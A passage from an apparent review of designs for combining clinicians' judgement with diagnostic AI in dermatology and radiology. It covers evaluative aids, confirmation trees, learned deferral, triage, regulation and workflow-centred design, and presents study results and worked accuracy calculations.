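A dermatologist who thinks the model has misjudged the streaks in a lesion can change the model's entry for them, and the software updates its list of suggested diagnoses. In one example, correcting a feature adds melanoma to the list. The list is a prediction set, built to contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, and the user can add other diagnoses. The user can also mark a suspicious area, and the software proposes features that might be present there. Under each diagnosis, the display separates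 supporting from contradicting features and uses colour to show which ones the user has confirmed. The user can move a feature from one group to the other, but the designers expect this to be rare because dermatologists largely agree on what the standard features mean.

### What clinicians asked for

The Queensland group behind this prototype also held design workshops with dermatologists of varying experience. Miller, Zheng and colleagues report in *Clinically-aligned AI for diagnosis in dermatology* that the dermatologists valued a tool that supported thinking together, took account of how clinicians usually reach decisions, and helped them see why it treated a feature as important. They also worried about "gaming the system". The published abstract does not explain the phrase, but they may have meant that a clinician could keep editing features until the display favoured the diagnosis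 they already wanted. A controlled study with members of the International Dermatology Society is under way.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) shows how such requests can arise. It reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing an aid that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians tried the aid on nine infants, seeing the estimate only after deciding on treatment. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need. They got no useful answers, so they showed the bare estimate and waited for questions.

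For the first infant, the model estimated a low risk, the clinicians agreed, and nobody asked any questions. For the second, the model estimated a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see "what the model has seen". The developers had also noticed that clinicians who disagreed with one another replayed a few seconds of video until they agreed on what it showed. The developers therefore added a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts with a high estimated risk. For the third infant, the risk rose near the end of the video. The clinicians replayed that part and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if nothing else is wrong.

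The model estimated a 76% risk for the eighth infant, but the clinicians had concluded that the risk was low. One clinician first wondered, "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and did a structured assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues interpret the case as support for evaluative AI. The case does suggest that experts care more about checking a model's output against their own observations than about how the model works. But this aid gave a risk estimate for every infant, and the graph listed no evidence against it. The clinicians were examining a recommendation, as they would under the recommend-and-explain view. The study recorded how they used the graph but did not measure whether their diagnoses improved. It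 was also very small, and two of its authors had taken part in the project as informants.

### The objection that it takes too much effort

Miller admits that Prudence makes people do more work. A reader has to propose a diagnosis, read the evidence, and perhaps repeat the process for two or three other diagnoses, instead of just glancing at a label. If people ignore explanations, they may also ignore evidence.

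Miller replies that people are more likely to engage with an aid that follows their way of thinking and leaves them in control. The aid can also save some work by setting aside unlikely diagnoses. In Miller's sketch of a skin-cancer tool, three of the seven diagnoses appear in bold, and the user looks at the evidence for those. Replaying the video took the Norwegian clinicians extra time. Sporsem and colleagues consider that time worthwhile when the stakes are high, but warn that hospitals hoping for faster work will be disappointed. Miller's reply is reasonable for rare and difficult cases, but most routine image reading calls for other designs.

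### The objection that evidence can steer as strongly as a verdict

Hiding the model's answer may accomplish little if the user can work it out. Le and colleagues show that when all the diagnoses start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight of evidence. A user can add up the evidence for each diagnosis, or just notice which one has the most positive entries. A shortlist also steers the user, especially when it has only one item.

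Designers also have a reason to make the aid steer experts more. A dermatologist who is sure that a lesion is harmless will not ask for the evidence on melanoma. QMR had the same weakness. Miller suggests that the aid could intervene when its assessment differs strongly from the user's choice. This would help with confident mistakes, but an aid that interrupts to propose melanoma is recommending a diagnosis.

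Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, proposing that the aid rank the hypotheses openly. Evidence and hypotheses are points in a network, joined by links of support or attack. Each point has a starting weight, which a formula adjusts according to the strength of the points that support or attack it. Evidence can also support or attack other evidence, which a simple sum of weights doesn't allow. For example, hair lying across a lesion could weaken the finding of an irregular border without counting directly for or against any diagnosis. The ranking also follows sensible rules, for example that new evidence for a hypothesis never lowers its rank. It is unclear whether existing formulas prevent a tiny change in the evidence from reordering the whole list.

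Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as an expression of the system's preferences rather than a decision, because the user can dispute any part of it. The distinction is fair, but a ranked list with a clear winner looks much like an oracle's answer with its reasoning shown. Users who can dispute the evidence can also enter misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident, a problem similar to the dermatologists' worry about gaming. The proposal is still theoretical, and it assumes that someone has already built the network of arguments correctly.

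The best reply to this objection is that evaluative AI does not have to be neutral, as long as it makes the opposing evidence as easy to see as the supporting evidence. An expert who leans towards the leading diagnosis will then still come across the reasons to doubt it. Experiments can test whether hiding the answer adds any further benefit, but the first two, Le and colleagues' study of lay people judging house prices and *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), gave different results.

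### The objection that the concepts can be wrong

An aid that reports an irregular border where there is none gives false evidence in terms familiar to a dermatologist. One reply is that the dermatologist can see and correct this mistake, but couldn't do so if the aid gave only a score.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each used a concept bottleneck model to diagnose ten images of melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis. The model displayed its diagnosis and its concepts. Participants could change any concept with a slider, and the model's diagnosis updated immediately. The model was right on seven of the ten images.

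Seven participants made 93 changes in total. The changes often made the concepts more accurate, but only 14 of them altered the model's diagnosis, and its diagnoses did not become more accurate overall. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But it shows that correcting the evidence does not always correct the diagnosis, because the model may give little weight to the features dermatologists care about.

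Participants chose the model's original diagnosis less often on images where they changed a concept (66%) than on the others (82%). Furby and colleagues suggest that using the sliders brought trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%, but the difference could equally arise because people use the sliders when they already disagree with the model. In a companion study, 104 people played blackjack with a similar aid. The sliders increased their agreement with the model, and some of that added trust was misplaced.

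High reported accuracy for concepts is not very reassuring either. The skin model identified concepts with about 91% accuracy, but the study required a concept to appear in only 50 of roughly 3,900 images. For a concept that rare, a program that always answered "absent" would be right about 99% of the time.

Some of these faults may be temporary, since this model and EvaSKan both use network designs from around 2016 and 2017, and newer models may recognise concepts more reliably. But better recognition would not fix a model that weighs the concepts badly. The weighting is easier to check in a model that uses the weight of evidence than in the final layers of Furby and colleagues' network, where the effect of one concept can depend on all the others. For example, a hospital can count cases to check whether a blue-white veil is ten times as common in melanomas as in moles, which a dermatologist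 can't tell by eye.

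## The view that expert and model should judge separately

In both designs described so far, experts see the model's output while they are still making up their minds. Proponents of separate judgement consider this a mistake. They argue that the expert should read the image without seeing any output, the model should process the same image, and a rule chosen in advance should settle any disagreement.

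The argument for separate judgement is that agreement between expert and model is better evidence when neither has seen the other's answer. Suppose a reader answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 75% of cases, a model does so in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in about 60 and both wrong in about 5, so when they agree, they are right about 92% of the time. If the reader instead sees the model's answer first and always adopts it, they agree in every case but are right in only 80%, so the reader's agreement adds no information. Few experts copy a model so completely, but agreement also becomes less informative when an expert leans towards the model's answers without being able to tell which are right. This also reduces the number of disagreements, about 35 in the first example, that would have marked cases for a second look.

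### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a very simple rule of this kind:

1. An expert and the model each give a yes-or-no answer without seeing the other's.
2. If the answers match, that answer is final.
3. If they differ, a second expert judges the case, and the second expert's answer is final.

Let pH be each expert's accuracy and pAI the model's, and assume that all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways, shown here for pH = 75% and pAI = 80%.

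| First expert | Model | Second expert | Probability | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Not consulted | pH·pAI | 0.6000 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | pH²(1 − pAI) | 0.1125 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − pH)·pAI·pH | 0.1500 |
| Total | | | | 0.8625 |

The tree is right 86.25% of the time, more often than either the expert or the model alone. It requires a second expert when either the first expert or the model is right, but not both. This happens in 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% of cases, so the average case takes 1.35 human readings. A majority vote among three experts, with the third consulted only to break a tie, would be right 84.4% of the time and take about 2.4 readings.

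The tree beats the three-expert vote whenever the model is more accurate than the average expert, but it beats the model alone only when the model is less than 90% accurate. The tree overrides the model only when both experts disagree with it. Each expert's odds of being right are 3 to 1, so when two independent experts agree, their odds are 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If the model were right 95% of the time, the tree would be right only 91.9% of the time, because the experts would overturn more correct answers than incorrect ones. As models improve and experts' accuracy stays the same, the model alone will outperform the tree on more tasks.

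The model's threshold also gives a clinic some control over which errors the tree makes. If the threshold is so low that the model flags every image, the tree flags a patient when either expert does. If it is so high that the model flags nothing, the tree flags a patient only when both experts do. Thresholds in between let the clinic balance missed disease against false alarms more finely, which is hard to do by asking radiologists to be a little more cautious.

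### Shared mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because some findings, such as a faint nodule behind a rib, are hard for any reader or model to detect. Suppose the reader and the model keep the same accuracies but are both wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 5. They are then both right in 70 cases and disagree in only 15. If the second expert is right in three quarters of those 15, the tree's accuracy falls to 81.25%, compared with 80% for the model alone. Agreement also becomes less reliable, with the shared answer right 82% of the time instead of 92%.

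When the first expert is wrong and the model is right, a second expert has a chance to correct the error, but may repeat it if both experts had the same training.

Berger and colleagues measured both kinds of overlap in six sets of past judgements, two on skin cancer and the others on deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. In five of the six, people's answers resembled other people's more than they resembled the model's, which is a reason to give one of the votes to a model. The tree was more accurate than a three-person vote in every set, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the model alone in all six. On this evidence, a hospital would need a reason other than average accuracy to choose the tree over full automation.

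People may be able to help more in other tasks. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining doctors and models did better than either alone, because doctors and models made different errors. However, the cases in that study were written descriptions of patients, which contain more varied information than image readers work with.

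When expert and model make the same mistake, the tree accepts it without further review. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this false confirmation and considers it very hard to detect. It also describes a dispute in medical ethics over how to deal with it. Kempt and Nagel would accept a model's opinion as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's, which is close to the tree's rule. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the model agrees. By the numbers above, false confirmation accounts for 5 of the tree's roughly 14 errors per 100 cases when errors are independent, and 15 of about 19 when they are shared. A second human reading of every case would remove most of the saving in work, so the choice depends on how often a particular model and its readers make the same mistake, which a clinic can estimate from past cases with known outcomes.

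### Independent judgement compared with advice

The most direct evidence for this view comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the model's answer and then decides. The paper re-analysed ten datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Two came from dermatologists judging skin lesions and two from doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. The other six covered online reviews, news headlines, deepfakes and rearrest. Each experiment had recorded judgements made without advice, so the researchers could work out what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people.

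The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Its advantage in the pooled data was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The difference arose in the one-third of cases where the person and the model disagreed.

| When person and model disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tree's second person was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
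| Model right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

In 100 cases, the tree gains about eight correct answers from the first row and loses about four from the second. Advised people mostly kept the answer they already had. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice in the second row, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice. In at least two of the experiments, they had recorded their answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

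Berger and colleagues put this into a formula. Let H be the rate at which people adopt correct advice that contradicts them, and F the rate at which they adopt incorrect advice. An advised person's accuracy is then

pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − F) + (1 − pH)·pAI·H.

With the accuracies from the earlier example and the pooled rates of H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, the advised reader's accuracy is 78.8%, below the model's own 80% and well below the tree's 86.25%. To match the tree, the advised reader would have to adopt correct advice 71% of the time while rejecting 80% of the wrong advice. Aids that explain their answers or display evidence are meant to help readers tell correct advice from wrong advice. The tree doesn't require that skill, only a second expert who is good at reading images.

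That requirement is not always met. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the model was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so the second person's vote was close to chance. People who took more of the advice would have done at least as well as the tree. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than 11 of them, and the three that were more accurate than the tree all came from the hotel experiment. Among dermatologists, advice with explanations did no better than plain advice, and the tree did three points better.

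To reach this accuracy, the tree needed a second person for 22% of book reviews and 49% of hotel reviews. When the model was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received advice. That loss was acceptable because the model was right in 77% of cases. At a hospital where the model has become less accurate, as happened with oedema at Stanford, the same trade-off could do more harm than good.

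The comparison is also uneven, since the tree had a second person's judgement on up to half of the cases while the advised person worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage must come from the extra person rather than from independence. No one in these experiments worked in a confirmation tree. In a clinic, the second expert would know that the case was disputed because they had been consulted, and might read it differently. With seven possible diagnoses instead of two answers, the two experts and the model could each choose a different one, and the rule would need another step.

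The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the second person, who breaks ties between the first person and the model. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy and found that a tree with a weak second person did worse than advice, no matter who went first. With a strong second person, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and by about 6 for the strongest. A hospital could therefore have trainees read images first and senior radiologists read only the disputed cases. The trainees would keep practising without help, which may protect them from deskilling.

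Whether the tree saves work depends on what it replaces. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, so the tree would remove a large share of the readings there. It would add some readings in a clinic where one dermatologist assesses each mole.

### Learned deferral

A confirmation tree still needs an expert for every case, whereas deferral leaves some cases to the model alone and sends the rest to a person. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a common version, which refers a case whenever the model's confidence is low. But if an X-ray is blurred, the radiologist may not be able to read it either, and then the referral gains nothing. Methods known as "learning to defer" therefore also use records of human decisions, so that they refer cases where people are likely to do better than the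 model.

A well-known example is complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow, or CoDoC, which a group mostly from Google and DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the details. Hospitals usually cannot alter a commercial model, so CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score. Developers train it on past cases, using the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. CoDoC estimates how often the clinicians and the model are right at each score, with missed disease and false alarms weighted as the hospital chooses. It then refers a case to clinicians if they do better than the model at that score. Past cases include few cancers, so CoDoC also smooths its estimates to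 keep a handful of unusual patients from determining which cases it refers.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. Cases the model did not settle went through the standard British process, in which two radiologists read the mammogram and a third may arbitrate.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
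| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC matched the radiologists' detection of cancer, recalled 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and used a third of the readings. It improved only three of the five commercial systems tested for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays in Bangladesh. It barely improved the two most accurate systems, even when the researchers trained its rule on the test cases, which should have inflated its results. Without any referrals, those two systems already did markedly better than the radiologists.

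All these results come from simulations on old records, and the models date from 2022 or earlier. The radiologists had read a normal mix of patients. If a model removed the easy cases, the remaining cases would be harder and more likely to involve disease, and readers might change how readily they flag a case.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for ordinary deferral. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a model's output. The model judged 92.0% of the findings correctly, the unaided radiologists 91.9%, and a learned rule for choosing between them only 92.0%. When the rule could also send a case to a radiologist together with the model's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

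This gain is large, but the rule apparently achieved it by learning who was better at each finding, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so the gain does not show that the software could recognise difficult images. The researchers had also merged the radiologists' answers into one composite reader, and a single radiologist on duty may be less consistent. The improvement depended on sometimes showing the radiologist the model's answer, which is awkward for the view that the two should judge separately.

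### Triage and separate roles

Triage by model score is simpler still. The model scores every image, and a fixed cut-off determines how much human attention each gets. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If only the high-scoring ones had gone to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers screening had found. The 2.7% does not account for any cancers the radiologists overlooked and the model might have caught. The study was retrospective, unlike a large Swedish trial that used AI to support mammography in routine screening.

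Triage relies heavily on the model's negative results, which are easy to overrate when disease is rare. In the earlier screening example, nearly every negative result was correct, yet the aid missed one of the ten patients with the disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* therefore advises against ruling out a significant finding from a negative result alone. It reviewed 21 studies, only one of which was a randomised trial.

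The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued more broadly for dividing the work in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises their argument. They argue that radiologists working with a model tend either to disregard its suggestions or to rely on them too much, because they do not know when to trust it. An experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues also supported delegating whole cases rather than having the model assist with them.

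Rajpurkar and Topol describe several ways to divide the work. The model could go first and prepare the patient's history for the radiologist. The radiologist could go first and leave the model to draft the report and recommend follow-up. Or the hospital could send some cases to the model, some to a radiologist and some to both. Rajpurkar and Topol prefer this last arrangement, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. A hospital might also switch between arrangements, for example by having the model review chest X-rays first overnight and the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

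This proposal protects the radiologist's judgement from the model's influence, but it gives up much of the value of independent judgement. The confirmation tree detects errors by comparing two answers to the same question. If a case goes only to the model or only to a radiologist, there is no second answer to compare. Allocation is therefore only as safe as the rule that assigns the cases, and that rule usually relies on the model's own score. Rajpurkar and Topol present the proposal as a framework to test, and call for pilot programmes in working clinics and for independent bodies to certify the systems.

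### Who answers for the decision

Patients and courts generally expect a person to answer for a diagnosis. The confirmation tree can meet that expectation, since at least one expert has independently reached every final answer. A hospital would still have to decide in advance that responsibility passes to the second expert when the first is outvoted. Deferral and triage are harder to reconcile with that expectation because no clinician looks at some of the scans. Somebody can answer for buying the model, setting the cut-off and auditing the results, but no clinician can say why a particular patient's unread scan looked normal.

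In the United States, image aids remain regulated devices, but that status does not in itself require a person to approve each result. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Other rules, such as those on who may interpret a mammogram, can still require a physician. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, but Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects little effect on traditional radiology software, as Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

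Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or disregard an output, and stop the system. Oversight must match the risk, but the article does not require a person to approve every output. It requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. None of this applies to medical aids yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

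Some software already works without a radiologist's approval. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. A screening programme using it this way has no independent reading of those mammograms, so it would learn of a missed cancer only from an audit, a later screen or a patient who returns with symptoms.

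## The view that design should start from the expert's work

The fourth view is that designers should first find out whether experts need help deciding what an image shows. Explaining a diagnosis, replacing it with evidence and comparing it with an independent reading are all ways to help with that decision. But experts also spend time choosing which scan to open, finding last year's scan, measuring things and writing reports. An aid may do more good by helping with these tasks than by supplying a label the expert could have given unaided.

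Developers often start instead with whatever labelled images they have, train a model on them and then look for a use for it. A model built this way can give a correct output too late to help. *Towards Clinically Useful AI* (Zając, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aid for deciding whether to admit heart patients at an American university hospital. The aid needed test results that reached the hospital's computers only after a doctor had made the decision.

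### Chest X-rays in Denmark and Kenya

Between 2021 and 2023, Zając and colleagues spent 67 hours observing 18 radiologists and four radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) at four sites in Denmark and five in Kenya. While the radiologists worked, the researchers asked questions such as "Can you imagine how AI could help you right now?" Thirteen of the radiologists had some experience with AI, but only one used it every day.

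The type of site affected how radiologists worked more than the country did. A specialised hospital in Kenya handled chest X-rays more like a specialised hospital in Denmark than like a small Kenyan clinic. The researchers had expected very different ways of working in the two countries, because Denmark has one radiologist for every 12,000 people and Kenya has one for about 265,000. They grouped the radiologists' problems and requests into five pairs.

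| Stage of work | Problem | What the radiologists wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a case | More X-rays arrive than the staff can report | Send probably normal images to juniors and the rest to seniors |
| Choosing a case | Unexpected emergencies sit unnoticed in the queue | Move likely emergencies to the top |
| Interpreting | Some findings are faint or ambiguous | Give a second opinion on difficult cases |
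| Interpreting | Measuring and comparing images takes time | Measure features and show changes since earlier X-rays |
| Reporting | A report can leave out a finding | Check the finished report against the image |

Only the third request is for the usual kind of image aid. Most of the others still need a model that can detect disease accurately, but the radiologist sees something other than a diagnosis.

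Reordering the queue is a good example. The doctor who orders an X-ray can mark it as urgent, but won't know to do so if the patient has a collapsed lung that nobody suspects. An aid that looks for collapsed lungs could move such a patient forward. If it raises a false alarm, one patient moves ahead of others unnecessarily. If it misses an emergency, that patient may wait a little longer than before, but a radiologist still reads the X-ray. This makes reordering safer than the triage schemes in which nobody reads the low-scoring images. Too many alarms would still make it useless. At one Kenyan hospital, the system marked every examination as urgent, so the radiologists ignored the marking.

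Comparing an image with earlier ones helps radiologists make a diagnosis. One Danish radiologist called old X-rays "gold", because a shadow that looked exactly the same five years ago is probably not cancer. But radiologists had to open the old images one by one, which was hard to justify on a busy day. They also measured hearts by hand, since a heart more than half as wide as the chest may be enlarged. Software could measure the heart and chest and draw both widths on the image, so that a radiologist could check the measurements at a glance, which a score alone would not allow.

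The radiologists did not all want the same findings flagged. Most thought detecting a collapsed lung would be extremely useful, but a specialist who read X-rays taken after surgery, where collapsed lungs are common, said they were easy to see without help. Air in the abdomen is normal after an operation but alarming in a patient who has not had one. Zając and colleagues therefore recommend letting each site choose what the aid looks for and what counts as an emergency. This would reduce pointless alarms but also make the aid harder to evaluate, because results from one hospital's settings might not apply to another's.

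### Findings that radiologists leave out on purpose

Checking reports for omissions is harder than it sounds because radiologists omit many findings deliberately, though it does let the radiologist reach a judgement before seeing any output. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) interviewed 17 radiologists and trainees over 18 months in 2019 and 2020 and watched some of them at work for about 30 hours. One radiologist explained that he would not report a calcification (a small hardened spot) in the lungs of a 75-year-old, because it was probably left over from childhood and would not affect treatment. But he would describe harmless cysts in the liver if the patient also had cancer there.

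A program that only compared the report with the image would flag the calcification as a mistake. To avoid this, it would need to know the patient's age and history and the reason for the scan. The same information can change the diagnosis. In one case, software labelled cavities in a patient's lungs as tuberculosis, but a trainee ruled this out because the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes pointed to pneumonia. In another, the software labelled very large lungs as normal. The trainee agreed, but only after checking that the patient had no lung symptoms and had the tall, thin build that naturally comes with large lungs. The software in this study used only the images. Newer models that also read medical notes could avoid some of these mistakes.

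A drafted report would also have to suit the person receiving it. A Kenyan radiologist told Zając and colleagues that nurses at a remote clinic who read "pneumonia" in a report would give a child antibiotics whether or not the child had symptoms, so the radiologist told the nurses what to check before treating. A draft could describe the image perfectly and still leave out these instructions.

### What experts want alongside a diagnosis

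When experts do want a diagnosis from the model, their needs depend on their experience. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI in their jobs, including six doctors, two of them radiologists. Experts wanted short signals that supported or challenged their judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasons they could learn from. The systems they used gave everyone the same display.

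One of the radiologists also wanted a warning when a scan differed from the training images, for example in slice thickness or angle. Such a warning might have alerted a Stanford radiologist to the unreliable "no oedema" labels. Several participants wanted the system to show which alternatives it had rejected and why. These ideas are useful, but two radiologists are too few to show how common such wishes are.

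For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma. None had used AI with patients, and 11 worked at a clinic where Göndöcs was a manager. Eleven of the 17 thought of AI as a tool, three as an assistant and three as a colleague they could discuss a case with. The three who thought of it as a colleague had all practised for three years or less, while everyone with more than ten years' experience wanted a tool.

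Some of the dermatologists' requests were for help before or between diagnoses, such as scanning the whole body for suspicious moles or comparing photographs of the same mole over time. The dermatologists also wanted scientific evidence that the system worked and details of how its developers had built it. Many realised that they might never learn how it had reached a particular prediction. Developers could provide much of the evidence and detail once, before a clinic adopts the aid, instead of adding an explanation to every image.

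### Birds and camera traps

Birdwatchers face a similar problem when an app names a bird they are unsure about. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some knew almost nothing about birds, while others had watched them for years or worked with them. Nearly all trusted the app in general, but many still checked its individual answers.

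Experienced users considered whether the species was common in the area, which amounts to using a base rate. They were also more sceptical when the bird was one of the many small brown species that even ornithologists confuse. Some compared the bill and markings in their photograph with the app's reference pictures. Others tried to see a bird that the app had identified by sound, or asked a more experienced birdwatcher. A few ignored any answer they couldn't confirm.

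Three users with little knowledge of birds said they could not judge how accurate the app was. One said it had been "perfect" as far as they knew, but admitted they would not recognise a mistake. Such users can compare a bird with reference pictures, but the pictures do not show them which markings matter. An aid for beginners might therefore have to point out the differences between similar species, while an expert may need only the pictures.

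*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) draws on the same interviews and covers what users wanted from explanations. One user wanted the app to mark where in a recording it had detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. The Norwegian clinicians likewise wanted to know where to look, and the graph let them replay the relevant seconds of an infant's video.

Ecologists who use camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, have to process huge numbers of images, and naming the species is only one part of the job. *CamAgent* (2026) describes researchers moving data by hand between recognition software, spreadsheets and their own scripts before they can run a statistical analysis. A more accurate classifier would not remove that manual work, so the paper proposes using a language model to coordinate the steps.

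The most useful output can also be a probability that no person reads. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a model that scored the body condition of deer in 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, which would have taken more than five months by hand. The model was less reliable than a person, so the researchers combined its confidence scores with a small number of human judgements in a statistical analysis. This works because ecologists are interested in the whole population and can allow for errors in individual images, whereas a radiologist has to get each patient right.

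### Designing an aid for prostate MRI

Plinz-Saßmannshausen, Ontika and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a human-centered AI solution with radiologists to improve prostate cancer diagnosis*, followed most of the steps this view recommends. They began by observing the work, and over two and a half years with German radiology centres they held 11 observation sessions of three to five hours each and 11 interviews. They saw radiologists measure the prostate's length, width and height on the scan, work out its volume on a calculator, and divide the patient's PSA level by that volume. PSA is a blood protein that can rise because of cancer or simply because the prostate is large, and dividing by the volume helps to separate the two. Radiologists also marked suspicious areas by hand on a printed map of the prostate and corrected errors in dictated reports.

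The next step was to find where errors and delays arose. The calculations took time, and different radiologists could get different volumes. Radiologists usually estimate the volume as about 0.52 × length × width × height. For a prostate measuring 5 by 4 by 4 cm, this gives about 42 ml. With a PSA level of 6 ng/ml, the PSA density is then 0.14. If another radiologist measures the height as 3.6 cm, the volume falls to about 37 ml and the density rises to 0.16. Doctors often treat 0.15 as a warning level, so a difference of 4 mm could affect whether the patient has a biopsy.

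To address these problems, radiologists, developers, designers and students sketched possible aids in two workshops, and the researchers developed the sketches into working screens. The resulting design outlines the prostate, calculates its volume and the PSA density, fills in the map and prepares part of the report. The form follows the order in which radiologists already work, and they can correct the entries. The aid also marks suspicious areas and suggests a score for how likely each is to be a significant cancer, so starting from the expert's work did not rule out recommending an answer. Most of the radiologists preferred to look at the scan before seeing the AI's results, so a later version let them turn the results off.

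Eight radiologists tried the prototypes. They liked the automatic calculations and reports but found faults that the designers had missed. Some marks on the map did not match the anatomy. One radiologist could not tell which entry in the list referred to which area on the scan. Another suggested using colours to distinguish the areas. The designers added them, but two radiologists then mistook the colours for a sign of how severe the cancer was.

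The last step, a test in routine use, has not yet been done. The prototype displayed results the researchers had prepared in advance, and the study did not measure whether it saved time or improved diagnoses. A proper test would compare similar cases read with and without the aid, recording reading time, errors in volume, missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. It would need to include scans that the software outlines badly, because correcting the outlines could take up the time saved on calculations. One radiologist thought that correcting a wrong suggestion would still be quicker than entering everything by hand, but worried about losing intuition.

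### What accuracy and reliance leave out

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers too often judge medical aids by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the model was trained for. A radiologist might use the prostate aid's volume and map but ignore its cancer score. An experiment that recorded only whether the radiologist accepted the score would miss most of the aid's benefit.

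Partial use is one of their reasons. Another is that an aid may have a different role in a clinic than in an experiment. Doctors may consider a recommendation carefully in a study, but in a hospital it is useless if the software displays it after they have ordered the treatment. The model's task is also only part of the doctor's job, so even a wrong diagnosis might prompt a further test that helps the patient. Finally, people find uses that designers did not plan, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues.

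Sivaraman and colleagues would make experiments more like real work, for example by asking radiologists to write a diagnosis in their own words instead of accepting or rejecting a label. They would still measure trust and reliance where these fit the aid's role. This approach is sensible for an aid that orders a queue or measures a heart. For an aid that gives diagnoses, accuracy still matters a lot, because a wrong diagnosis is at least as likely to lead to a needless biopsy as to a chance discovery. Researchers who define value broadly can also easily find some benefit in almost any aid. They can guard against this by choosing their outcome measure before the study starts.

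### Whether experts know what would help them

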